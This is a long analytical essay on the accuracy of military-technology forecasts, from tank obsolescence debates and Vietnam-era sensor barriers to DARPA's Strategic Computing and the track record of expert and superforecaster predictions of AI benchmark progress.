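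The Sagger missile's obvious weakness was that the gunner had to steer it all the way to the target, which took about 25 seconds at its full range of three kilometres. A burst of machine-gun fire or a few shells near him could make him miss. Within days, the Israelis brought infantry, mortars and artillery back alongside their tanks. Over the next two decades, engineers gave tanks layered armour, explosive blocks that disrupt an incoming warhead, and eventually small launchers that shoot missiles down. Most later studies also found that missiles had caused a minority of the Israeli losses and that tank guns had caused more.

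American M1 tanks then came through the 1991 Gulf War almost without loss. The forecasters of 1973 were right that a foot soldier could now destroy a tank from three kilometres away, but they had assumed that tank crews would keep fighting as they had in the first two days of that year's war. *The Big Three Revisited*, an article that compares the 1973 war with the one in Ukraine, concludes that the lessons the American general William DePuy drew from 1973 are probably still relevant. One was that tanks, infantry and artillery need to work together.

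People kept claiming that the tank was obsolete. In *Still King of the Killing Zone*, Mansoor (2023) remembers reading this in the early 1980s, shortly before he became an armour officer, in a newspaper article about tests of a guided artillery shell that could destroy a tank with one round. He later commanded a tank brigade in Iraq, and when he retired 26 years after reading the article, the tank was still in service.

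### Ukraine

The forecast that tanks were becoming obsolete returned in 2022, when photographs of wrecked Russian tanks filled the news. Lee (2022), in *The Tank Is Not Obsolete*, examined the losses counted by Oryx, a website that identifies destroyed and captured vehicles from published images. By September, Oryx had documented 994 lost Russian tanks and 244 Ukrainian ones. Crews had abandoned at least 340 of the Russian tanks, or 34%, down from 53% at the beginning of April.

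Many Russian tank crews in Ukraine probably ran out of fuel. T-80U-series tanks burn more fuel than other Russian models, and of 85 that were lost, 50 had been abandoned or captured. The tanks also lacked infantry. Russia had cut its mechanised infantry battalions from 460 men to 345, and many crossed the border at two-thirds to three-quarters strength, so some had only about 230. An adviser to Ukraine's top commander said that missiles had slowed the advance on Kyiv but artillery had destroyed it. Public footage makes missiles look more important, perhaps because soldiers are more likely to film a missile strike than a tank hitting a mine.

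Lee makes a similar argument about the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenian forces lost 255 tanks, of which 146 were destroyed, 83 of them by Turkish-made TB2 drones. But Azerbaijan had reportedly knocked out 60% of the local air defences in the first hour, and its own tanks then led the breakthrough in the flat south.

Lee was probably right about the spring of 2022, when he could point out that TB2s had not seriously threatened Russia's tanks, but much smaller and cheaper drones later did. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a battlefield so full of drones that they paralysed vehicle movement. The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* cites Oryx's count of 4,030 Russian tanks lost by 1 June 2025, between 1.2 and 1.4 times the number Russia had operational before the invasion.

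These totals imply that Russia lost about 155 tanks a month up to September 2022 and about 92 a month afterwards. The count doesn't include how many tanks were in action, so the lower rate doesn't show that tanks had become safer. Both armies increasingly kept their tanks hidden, fired from further back and attacked in small groups. Crews welded cages and metal sheds onto the hulls and added jammers. These measures saved some tanks, but a hidden tank that fires from several kilometres away serves as artillery instead of leading an advance.

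In June 2022, *Drones Will not Liberate Ukraine* (Kallberg, 2022) forecast that tanks would liberate the country instead. That September, Ukrainian armour helped retake most of the Kharkiv region in a few days. The forecast was right about that campaign but wrong about the one in the summer of 2023, when brigades with German-made Leopard tanks ran into deep minefields, artillery and helicopters, and gained little ground.

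Heavy losses alone were never a good reason to consider the tank obsolete. Cold War planners expected to lose thousands of tanks and armoured vehicles quickly in a war with the Soviet bloc, an analyst told Task & Purpose, and they bought tanks anyway. An essay for the Hoover Institution argues that fighting without armour is worse, citing a 2018 US Army study of the earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine that found far fewer casualties among armoured forces than among unprotected ones. The essay suggests that the US Marine Corps, which had given up its tanks, might want to reconsider.

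By late 2026 the forecast that tanks would become obsolete had still not come true. Poland signed a contract for another 180 South Korean tanks in August 2025, and *Imitating US Doctrine Cost Europe Its Heavy Combat Power* (Nemeth, 2026) treats the tanks that Canada, Germany and Britain gave up after 1990 as a shortfall. There is much better support for the weaker claim that attackers could no longer mass tanks for a deep advance where the enemy had enough drones and mines. Nobody yet knows whether that will last. Another essay for the Hoover Institution warned in 2023 that outsiders knew very little about the fighting. For example, drones had received much of the credit for stopping the Russian column north of Kyiv, although Ukrainian armoured brigades seem to have blocked its way.

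### Biddle's theory

In his 2004 book *Military Power*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle gives a general reason why forecasts based on weapons go wrong. By 1914 firepower could destroy any large body of troops moving in the open. By 1918 armies had learned to survive it by using cover and concealment, spreading out, firing to keep the enemy's heads down while small groups advanced, and combining infantry, artillery and tanks. Defenders arranged their positions in depth and held reserves behind them. Biddle calls these methods the modern system.

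Arithmetic shows why dispersal helps so much. Suppose a shell kills everyone within 18 metres, an area of about 1,000 square metres. It kills about ten of 100 soldiers spread evenly over one hectare, but only one if they spread out over ten hectares. A shell with twice the radius covers four times the area, but kills only four of the dispersed soldiers. The Dupuy Institute recounts that Trevor Dupuy, who studied battle statistics for the US Army in 1964, found a similar historical pattern, in which average daily casualty rates fell as weapons became deadlier.

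In Biddle's theory, new technology is devastating against an army that stays exposed and much less so against one that uses the modern system. One of his test cases is Operation Goodwood, a British attack in Normandy in July 1944. The British had more than a thousand tanks and enormous air support, but the Germans had prepared a defence many kilometres deep. The British advanced only a few miles and lost several hundred tanks.

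Biddle also checked whether the side with better technology usually wins. *The Future of Warfare Will Continue to Be Human* (Hickman, 2020) reports that that side won eight of the 16 wars between 1956 and 1992 for which Biddle had data. Hickman, a US Air Force officer, concludes that technological superiority predicts victory about as well as a coin toss and that AI is unlikely to change this. He also cautions that analysts in 1950 had as much reason to announce a revolution as those in 2020, because lethality has grown exponentially and an exponential curve seems to turn sharply upward in its latest years, whenever it is drawn.

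### Is technology really no better than a coin toss?

Sixteen wars are too few to support Hickman's conclusion. If the better-equipped side won 65% of wars, it would still win eight or fewer in about one of every six samples of 16. Wars are also a selected sample, because a government that knows it has worse weapons will usually avoid fighting unless it has some other advantage. Outcomes also depend on how much each side is willing to suffer, which is why the United States could win most of its battles in Vietnam and lose the war.

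Larger studies contradict the coin-toss result. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and military capability and found capability the strongest and most consistent predictor of victory in wars between states. The political scientist Michael Beckley studied 381 battles since 1900 and found that income per head was the best single predictor of the outcome, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010). He thinks counts of soldiers and spending fail because they ignore economic development. His result is a real problem for anyone who thinks technology is irrelevant. It is less of a problem for Biddle, because richer countries tend to have both better weapons and better-trained officers, and income can't separate the effects of the two.

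The 1991 Gulf War has the same ambiguity. Before the war, even the closest public estimate of American casualties was more than twice the actual number, most were over ten times too high, and some official projections were more than 200 times too high. Biddle blames methods that counted Iraq's equipment and ignored how badly its army would use it. But American crews also had thermal sights that let them hit Iraqi tanks before the Iraqis could see them. Biddle argues that such technology was so effective because Iraqi mistakes exposed their forces to it. That is plausible, though one war can't show how a skilled army with Iraq's tanks would have done.

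The theory's critics could also say that it is too easy to apply once the outcome is known, because any win can be credited to the modern system and any loss blamed on poor use of tanks. Lee's account of 2022 comes close to this, although the abandoned tanks and understrength battalions are independent evidence that the tanks were used badly. To avoid this problem, analysts have to rate an army's skill before the battle.

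Predicting how an army will use its tanks is very hard. Russian doctrine, exercises and recent wars had all emphasised combining tanks with infantry and artillery, so a forecaster who fully accepted Biddle's theory and studied the Russian army in 2021 might reasonably have predicted a competent invasion. Russia's political leaders then chose speed and secrecy, most soldiers learned they were going to war only hours before it began, and tank crews drove towards the cities unprepared for a fight. Biddle may be right about what decides battles, but his theory makes the forecast depend on how an army uses its forces, which is harder to observe in peacetime than a tank's armour.

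### What 423 battles add

Historians of the tank keep returning to a few famous battles, such as Sedan, Sinai and the road to Kyiv. Connable's book instead examines 423 cases of ground combat between 2003 and 2022. He coded features of each case and compared them with 20 cases from the Second World War. He found gradual, uneven change and no revolution. According to a summary by the bookseller Woodslane, tanks, artillery and infantry were still central to land warfare. Salinas writes in a review that Connable accepts that drones can help take a small trench line but finds that they had not yet made a larger breakthrough possible.

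A sample like this helps researchers avoid generalizing from a striking video. For example, they can test the claim that tanks no longer take part in successful attacks by counting the successful attacks that included tanks. The comparison with the past is weaker because 20 older cases give only a rough estimate. If a feature appeared in ten of them, its true frequency could plausibly have been between about 27% and 73%, even if the cases were a random sample. Connable can therefore rule out a very large change since 1945 more confidently than a moderate one.

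Connable acknowledges that the coding also involves judgement. The Strategic Studies Quarterly review of *Ground Combat* notes that Connable had few detailed reports on drones and doubted that any intelligence agency had representative data on them. His cases also end in 2022, before Ukraine and Russia were building drones by the million, so they can't show whether the tank's recent troubles resemble those of 1973.

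The database had grown to 600 entries by July 2025, according to *Marine veteran creates searchable database of global battles* (2025). Connable argues that NATO could already use it to help decide which weapons to buy. With enough battles from 2023 onwards, it could show how often attackers with tanks take ground compared with attackers without them, a baseline that both sides of the tank argument have lacked.

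## Forecasts about computers in war, 1960 to 2010

Tanks changed so slowly that officers could argue about much the same machine for a century. Computers changed far faster but at an unusually steady rate, so one engineer could make a very accurate forecast from a few numbers.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. That number had roughly doubled every year since 1959 and had reached about 64. He expected it to keep doubling every year for another ten years, which gives 64 × 2¹⁰, or about 65,000 components in 1975. He later counted nine doublings instead of ten, so his forecast was about twice the real number. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about 500.

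In 1975 Moore slowed his estimate to one doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so the new rule gives about 53 million for a processor in 2000. Intel's Pentium 4, released that year, had 42 million. Doubling every year would have given more than a trillion.

Progress under Moore's law was easier to forecast than progress in a weapons programme because many firms were working on the same problem and only one had to solve it. Suppose ten firms each try a different way to make the next generation of chips, and each has a 30% chance of success. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A weapons programme usually needs all its new parts to work. If it has ten, each with a 90% chance, they all work with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Real firms often get stuck on the same difficulty, so 97% is too high, but the chip makers' chances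 are still better. Customers also paid for every step, and chip makers came to plan their factories around the expected rate, which helped make the forecast come true.

Predicting in 1980 that military computers would become much faster took little skill, because it only required extending this trend. This may partly explain why forecasts about information technologies were more accurate than forecasts about physical ones. Between 1966 and 2009, the American armed forces made several much bigger forecasts, each of which depended on both cheaper computing and something that did not double every two years.

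### Igloo White and the automated battlefield

In 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, was looking for an alternative to bombing North Vietnam. The Jasons, a group of university scientists, proposed a barrier against troops and supplies moving south, with a fortified strip near the border between the two Vietnams and mines and sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos. They thought engineers could install it about a year after approval, using parts that were available or nearly so. McNamara put the cost at about $1 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004).

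The fortified strip never got beyond four separate strongpoints. But the sensor line in Laos, called Igloo White, began operating in November 1967, 14 months after McNamara appointed a general to build the barrier. Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three would survive. Some sensors picked up sound and others vibrations in the ground. Circling aircraft relayed the signals to a base in Thailand, where analysts used two IBM computers to work out a convoy's speed and direction. Bombers could sometimes arrive within five minutes.

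William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, had called the barrier "highly theoretical". In January 1968 he diverted some of its sensors to Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base, where they tracked the attackers so well that they won praise even from the Marines, who had opposed the barrier. By October 1969 Westmoreland was the Army's chief of staff and had changed his mind. "No more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield", he said in *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*. He expected computers and data links to locate, track and target enemy forces almost instantly. He also expected the first shot to kill almost certainly, so the Army would need fewer troops to hold an enemy in place. *Automated Intelligence for the Tactical Army, 1980/90* (1969), a study for the US Army Advanced Materiel Concepts Agency, allowed up to 20 years for the narrower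 goal of computers that would supplement or replace the main work of intelligence analysts in the field.

Khe Sanh was a poor sample to generalise from. The attackers had gathered around a known point, and almost anything that moved outside the base was hostile. On the trail, the sensors could monitor only the routes the Americans already knew about. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the US Air Force's official history, estimates that the trail network may have reached 12,000 miles of roads and paths.

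Electronic sensors improved quickly. According to *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, a 1971 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, one type of hand-placed sensor cost $1,165 in 1968 and lasted 45 days, or about $26 a day. By 1970 an improved model cost $825 and lasted 60 days, or about $14 a day. A forecaster who extended this trend would have been right about the sensors.

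The North Vietnamese used inexpensive countermeasures. They hung buckets of urine in trees to fool sensors that detected human scent, drove animals along the trail, and may have played recordings of trucks. A North Vietnamese general later said that his men could recognise a sensor drop because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle than on a bombing run. Once they knew roughly where the sensors were, they could destroy or avoid them.

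The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75%, which would leave 11,500. Both figures are doubtful, because the discount was arbitrary and hardly anyone could go into the jungle to count wrecks. Thomas Thayer, who had led a Pentagon office that analysed the war, estimated that more than two-thirds of the cargo sent down the trail reached the battlefield. Nalty estimates that the system cost about $2 billion to build and at least as much again to run.

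In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with several divisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that some of its tanks had come all the way down the Ho Chi Minh Trail undetected. More trucks on the trail could have meant either more infiltration or an invasion. An Air Force intelligence officer told Congress that the sensors had picked up unusual traffic, but that this had not revealed the switch from infiltration to a full-scale invasion.

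GAO also found no sign that sensors would reduce the number of people the armed forces needed, which had been one of Westmoreland's main hopes. When his ten-year forecast period ended in 1979, the Army had better sensors and computers but nothing like the battlefield he had described.

### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, then tried to make computers reason about a battle as well as report it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes its Strategic Computing programme as a ten-year, billion-dollar effort to develop machine intelligence. The Army would get a vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to advise fighter pilots, and the Navy software to help manage battles. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management* recounts that a DARPA manager outlined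 uses that would both suit the computing the agency expected to have and intrigue the armed services.

All three relied on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. With chip speeds doubling every two years, better chips alone would have taken about 14 years to make the fastest existing systems 120 times faster. DARPA hoped to reach that speed sooner by running many processors in parallel, and its investment in parallel computing succeeded.

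The programme had no comparable way to produce the rules. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, had taken 20 person-years to reach 475 rules. At that pace, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. Any two rules might also conflict, and the number of pairs rises from about 113,000 with 475 rules to 450 million with 30,000. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, reports that the hardware arrived but the expert systems did not scale up to use it. They also worked poorly with raw data such as images. The vehicles were slow and expensive, and small changes in the road or scenery disrupted their navigation.

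Roland and Shiman give a lot of attention to the programme's managers. The reviewer thinks the managers mattered much less than the state of the technology, since no reorganisation would have stopped a robot from running into trees. The arithmetic of the rules supports this view. Better managers might have noticed the problem sooner, but nobody had a method that would have solved it.

The programme's most profitable result was DART, software for planning military transport, rather than any of the three showpieces. DART reportedly saved more money during the 1991 Gulf War than all of Strategic Computing had cost. DARPA's director at the time said that it had repaid 30 years of the agency's spending on AI within months. He had an obvious reason to say so, and large savings could also mean that the earlier planning had been very inefficient.

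### Parnas's argument about missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. Officials had been confident about missile defence as early as 1966, when the secretary of the army said engineers had solved all the major problems of an earlier system. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* notes that the one site that grew out of this work opened in 1975 and shut within months, because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack.

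David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned US missile shield. He argued that nobody could have good reason to trust its software. The programmers would have to guess how Soviet missiles and decoys behaved, and the Soviets could change both. Other large programs become reliable because people use them and fix the faults they find, but this software would face its first realistic test in a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct a mistake.

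In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I*, a Pentagon official named Latham explains that a system meant to hit missiles while their engines were burning would have to act within two to three minutes of launch. It would also have to confirm that the launch wasn't a friendly one.

Parnas also explained why ordinary testing could not show that software was reliable. If a bridge holds 10 tons and 20 tons, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold 15. Engineers can't make the same inference about software, because changing one condition can make a program behave completely differently. If a program's behaviour depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are about a million combinations (2²⁰), and testing one a minute would take about two years. With 30 conditions, it would take about 2,000 years.

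The panel he had left replied that designers could split the shield into many largely independent parts and test each one. A fault in one part would then no longer disable the whole shield. But an attacker could still overload all the parts at once or exploit a mistake they shared, and testing the parts separately might not reveal either weakness.

The United States never built the shield, so Parnas's argument has not been tested directly, but the failure of a smaller system gave it some support. In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. After 100 hours of continuous running, a rounding error in the battery's clock had grown to a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than 500 metres. The designers had not expected anyone to run the system for so long. Corrected software reached the base the next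 day. Engineers could correct the Patriot after it failed, but they would have had no such chance with a shield that failed in a nuclear war.

### The revolution in military affairs

The 1991 Gulf War was also the optimists' best evidence. In the 1970s and 1980s the Pentagon had developed precision weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors to stop a Soviet tank army in Europe. In the Gulf, they helped to win a ground war in 100 hours, with far fewer American casualties than analysts had expected.

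Satellite navigation was part of this success. Each satellite in the American GPS network broadcasts the time, and a receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. It needs four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A timing error of a ten-millionth of a second puts the distance out by 30 metres. The network was still incomplete in 1991, but American units used it to cross a desert with few landmarks. By 1999 the Air Force was dropping GPS-guided bombs through cloud over Yugoslavia. Guided weapons made up about 8% of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in the 1991 war and about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

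Many officers concluded that a revolution in military affairs had begun. The Pentagon's Joint Staff set out its version in *Joint Vision 2010* (1996) and updated it in *Joint Vision 2020* (2000). The Joint Staff expected American forces to know more than any enemy, decide faster, strike accurately from a distance and protect themselves against attack. In 1997 the Air Force predicted that by 2025 it would be able to find and target "anything of consequence" that moved on the Earth's surface.

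Brookings' *Beware the “RMA’nia!”* challenged this before the end of the 1990s. It argued that faster networks do not help if sensors cannot identify targets, and even in 1991 some of the best aircraft radars had trouble telling tanks from trucks. In Mogadishu, Somalia, American forces had spotted and destroyed only about two of the 60 mortars fired at them. The essay also predicted that nuclear weapons would make wars between major powers rarer while small states and armed groups kept fighting, so American troops should expect to fight in cities and against guerrillas more often than in another desert war. That forecast was accurate for the next 20 years, and it was based on past conflicts rather than the trend in computing.

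Gentry (2002), in *Doomed to Fail*, reached a similar conclusion shortly before the invasion of Iraq. He expected enemies to hide among civilians and turn to attrition, because the United States was impatient and had few expensive precision weapons to spare. Andrew Bacevich, who led a think tank that favours military restraint, assessed the vision in 2020 in *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*, published in The American Conservative. He grants that it described the march to Baghdad accurately enough, but within weeks the campaign had turned into a long and bloody struggle. He blames planners who treated history, politics and culture as afterthoughts.

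The Joint Staff was mostly right about performance and fielding. Precision strikes and shared digital maps spread, and the Iraqi army collapsed in about three weeks. Bacevich is therefore too harsh in calling the document a hoax, but the Joint Staff was badly wrong to assume that these advantages would decide any war the country fought. Conetta (2006), in *We Can See Clearly Now*, explains that this mistake is hard to avoid because identifying a military revolution isn't enough. The theatre, the enemy and the objectives determine which parts of it matter. He notes that a country that plans to attack has an easier task, since it chooses the war it will start with. The United States had this advantage when it invaded Iraq, but not in the insurgency that followed.

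The sceptics also made predictions that came true late. Gentry warned that GPS signals were weak and that a Russian company sold a jammer for less than $4,000. Iraq tried jammers in 2003, but American aircraft destroyed them, at least one with a GPS-guided bomb. Twenty years later, Russian jamming had made the American Excalibur guided shell so inaccurate that Ukraine stopped using it, according to Ukrainian assessments reported by The Washington Post. A commander who had refused to rely on GPS in 2003 because of Gentry's warning would have given up a large advantage for no benefit.

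### Future Combat Systems

The US Army tried to build equipment for the revolution through Future Combat Systems, a programme that grew partly out of Scales's study. It was meant to replace the 70-ton tank with vehicles of about 20 tons that a transport aircraft could carry. Drones, sensors and a network were expected to let crews find the enemy first, so they would need less armour. The Army Science Board, a panel of advisers, looked for "revolutionary" possibilities in the idea.

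Congressional auditors reported in 2005 that only one of more than 50 critical technologies in the Army's Future Combat Systems program was mature. The original design had 18 weapons, vehicles and sensors, or 153 pairs that might have to exchange data. The estimated amount of software rose from about 34 million lines of code in 2003 to 95 million in 2008, and the Army's cost estimate rose from about $92 billion to $160 billion. The vehicles grew to nearly 30 tons as engineers added protection.

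Robert Gates, the defence secretary, cancelled the vehicles in 2009. He objected that their design relied on better information to make up for thinner armour, which did not reflect the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Bad timing, which Scales blames, can't be the whole explanation, because a crew with a perfect network can still drive over a bomb buried the night before, and its protection then depends on the armour.

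The Army kept some of the sensors and unmanned systems and planned to give them to all 73 of its combat brigades instead of a few special ones, as Defense Update reported. By 2011, after poor test results, it had dropped several of these too, including a new generation of sensors for soldiers to leave on the ground.

### Right, but 25 years late

Forces or companies did eventually reach some of these goals.

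| Goal | Due | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a battlefield around the clock | 1979 | About 2023, with drones over much of the front in Ukraine |
| Vehicle drives itself across country | 1993 | 2005, when five finished a 132-mile desert race run by DARPA |
| Accurate strikes in any weather | 2010 | 1999, against fixed targets |
| Information makes up for thin armour | About 2010 | Not reached |

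The accurate strikes came early because the bomb was already in development when the Joint Staff wrote its vision. The driverless vehicles came late. *ARPA and SCI* treats the failed vehicles of the 1980s as ancestors of DARPA's desert races and of Waymo, which opened driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 27 years after Strategic Computing ended. But modern driverless cars learn much of what they do from examples, not from 30,000 hand-written rules. DARPA correctly forecast what computers would be able to do, but not how they would do it. Armed forces now also have command software that does some of what DARPA had promised the Navy.

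Whether such a forecast counts as a success depends on who relied on it. A research funder may find 27 years acceptable. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit that arrives 25 years late is worth about 48% of its original value, and at 7% it is worth about 18%. The research then has to pay back two to five times as much to justify the same cost, which a technology as useful as a driverless car might well do.

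The same forecast is a failure for an officer designing a brigade. If the brigade has given up heavy armour because a network is supposed to protect it, its soldiers are in danger every year the network is late. Nalty's foreword makes the more hopeful point that what fails on one battlefield may succeed years later on another. That is a good reason to continue the research, but later success doesn't protect soldiers who fight before the technology works.

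A long delay can also change who benefits from a technology. Westmoreland forecast that constant surveillance would give American commanders a large advantage over their enemies. By the time cheap drones made such surveillance possible, both Russia and Ukraine could buy the parts, and each side's infantry had to hide from the other's cameras.

Some of the delay was foreseeable. In 1983 DARPA could project the speed of its computers from two decades of data. But its vehicle also depended on how many rules a specialist could write in a year and how reliably a computer could pick out the edge of a road, and DARPA had no comparable data for either.

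## How well experts have forecast AI

Researchers can now track progress in machine reasoning with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that each new AI model attempts. DARPA had no such record in 1983. If AI were as predictable as chips under Moore's law, forecasters could have predicted later scores by extending the trend in earlier ones.

### Forecasts made in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier contests to predict political events. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

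| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Brier score measures a forecast's error as (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts' forecast on the Olympiad question scores (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, and the superforecasters' forecast scores 0.95.

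The same people were too optimistic about plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes captured and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was about 0.01 million. Kott and Perconti had also found that forecasters did better with information technology than with physical machines, but these forecasters underestimated information technology.

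Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, saw much the same in forecasting contests he ran between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI reached scores on benchmarks such as MATH that forecasters had considered very unlikely. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters kept guessing too low. They usually assume that things change slowly, which works well for politics but probably made their AI forecasts worse.

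Individual participants in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts but still didn't beat the trend rule. These comparisons cover all 38 questions, many of them about rare events that never happened. Predicting no change works well for such questions, but it would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

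### One year ahead

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The research group Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results. The table leaves out a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, which is not scored as a percentage. The median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, and the result was 1.13.

| Benchmark | Best score by January 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
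|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts missed by 10 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. So benchmark scores were fairly easy to forecast a year ahead, at least in 2025. Some respondents had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, when scores jumped. Most had heard of the survey through an AI newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But respondents who expected this to happen after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well.

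Respondents were worse at forecasting outcomes outside the tests. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised three ratings, for which the median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

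The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions, made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Forecasters rarely publish their misses. Still, it is hard to judge skill from a 48% hit rate without a baseline, because bold predictions miss more often than safe ones.

### Measured trends and named achievements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating that time to a model's chance of success. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success.

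In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel how long this horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

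The panel's answers look like a sensible extension of the long-run trend. From 2019 to early 2025, task lengths doubled about every seven months. Doubling at that rate for the 8.4 months left in 2026 gives 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or 3.4 hours. Doubling every four months, which is closer to the pace of recent models, gives 6.4 hours, so the forecast depends on how much of the past the forecaster uses.

The measurements are also rough. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, the upper limit for one model, Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. At a doubling every seven months, a factor of 2.3 still equals more than eight months of progress.

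To forecast a named achievement, the forecaster must also decide what level of the measured quantity it requires. Suppose AI can do three-hour tasks, the length of task it can do doubles every seven months, and someone wants to know when it will plan a brigade's attack unaided. If that is like a 40-hour task, the answer is a little over two years. If it is more like a year's work, or 2,000 hours, the answer is about five and a half years. If the hard part is getting reliable reports from the front, being able to do longer tasks may not help at all.

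Forecasts based on the computing used to train models have the same limitation. If that computing quadruples every year, companies will use 64 times as much in three years, but nobody can tell from that which military jobs the resulting models can do.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Large surveys have asked AI researchers when unaided machines will outperform people at every task. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a median answer of 2061 from a 2016 survey. The median was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The estimate therefore moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, but 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, the first of the three conducted after ChatGPT's release.

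The 2023 respondents put full automation of all human occupations much later, in 2116. Since an occupation is made of tasks, that date should be fairly close to the 2047 date for tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question affected the answers more than knowledge of AI did. The 2047 date is therefore a poor guide to when AI will be able to do every task, though the sudden shift in the forecast is good evidence that progress had surprised the researchers.

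*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel that later answered METR's question. Its 339 experts mostly rejected AI company leaders' claims that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. In spring 2026 the median expert still expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in 2050 if it arrived this century. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work at a reasonable cost.

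### The Millennium Prize question

The expert panel forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven major mathematical questions chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. Murphy and colleagues report a median probability of 60% by 2040, with a quarter of the experts below 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports medians of only about 20% for 2030. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped run the panel, put the chance by 2030 at 40%. He gave the most weight to a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one.

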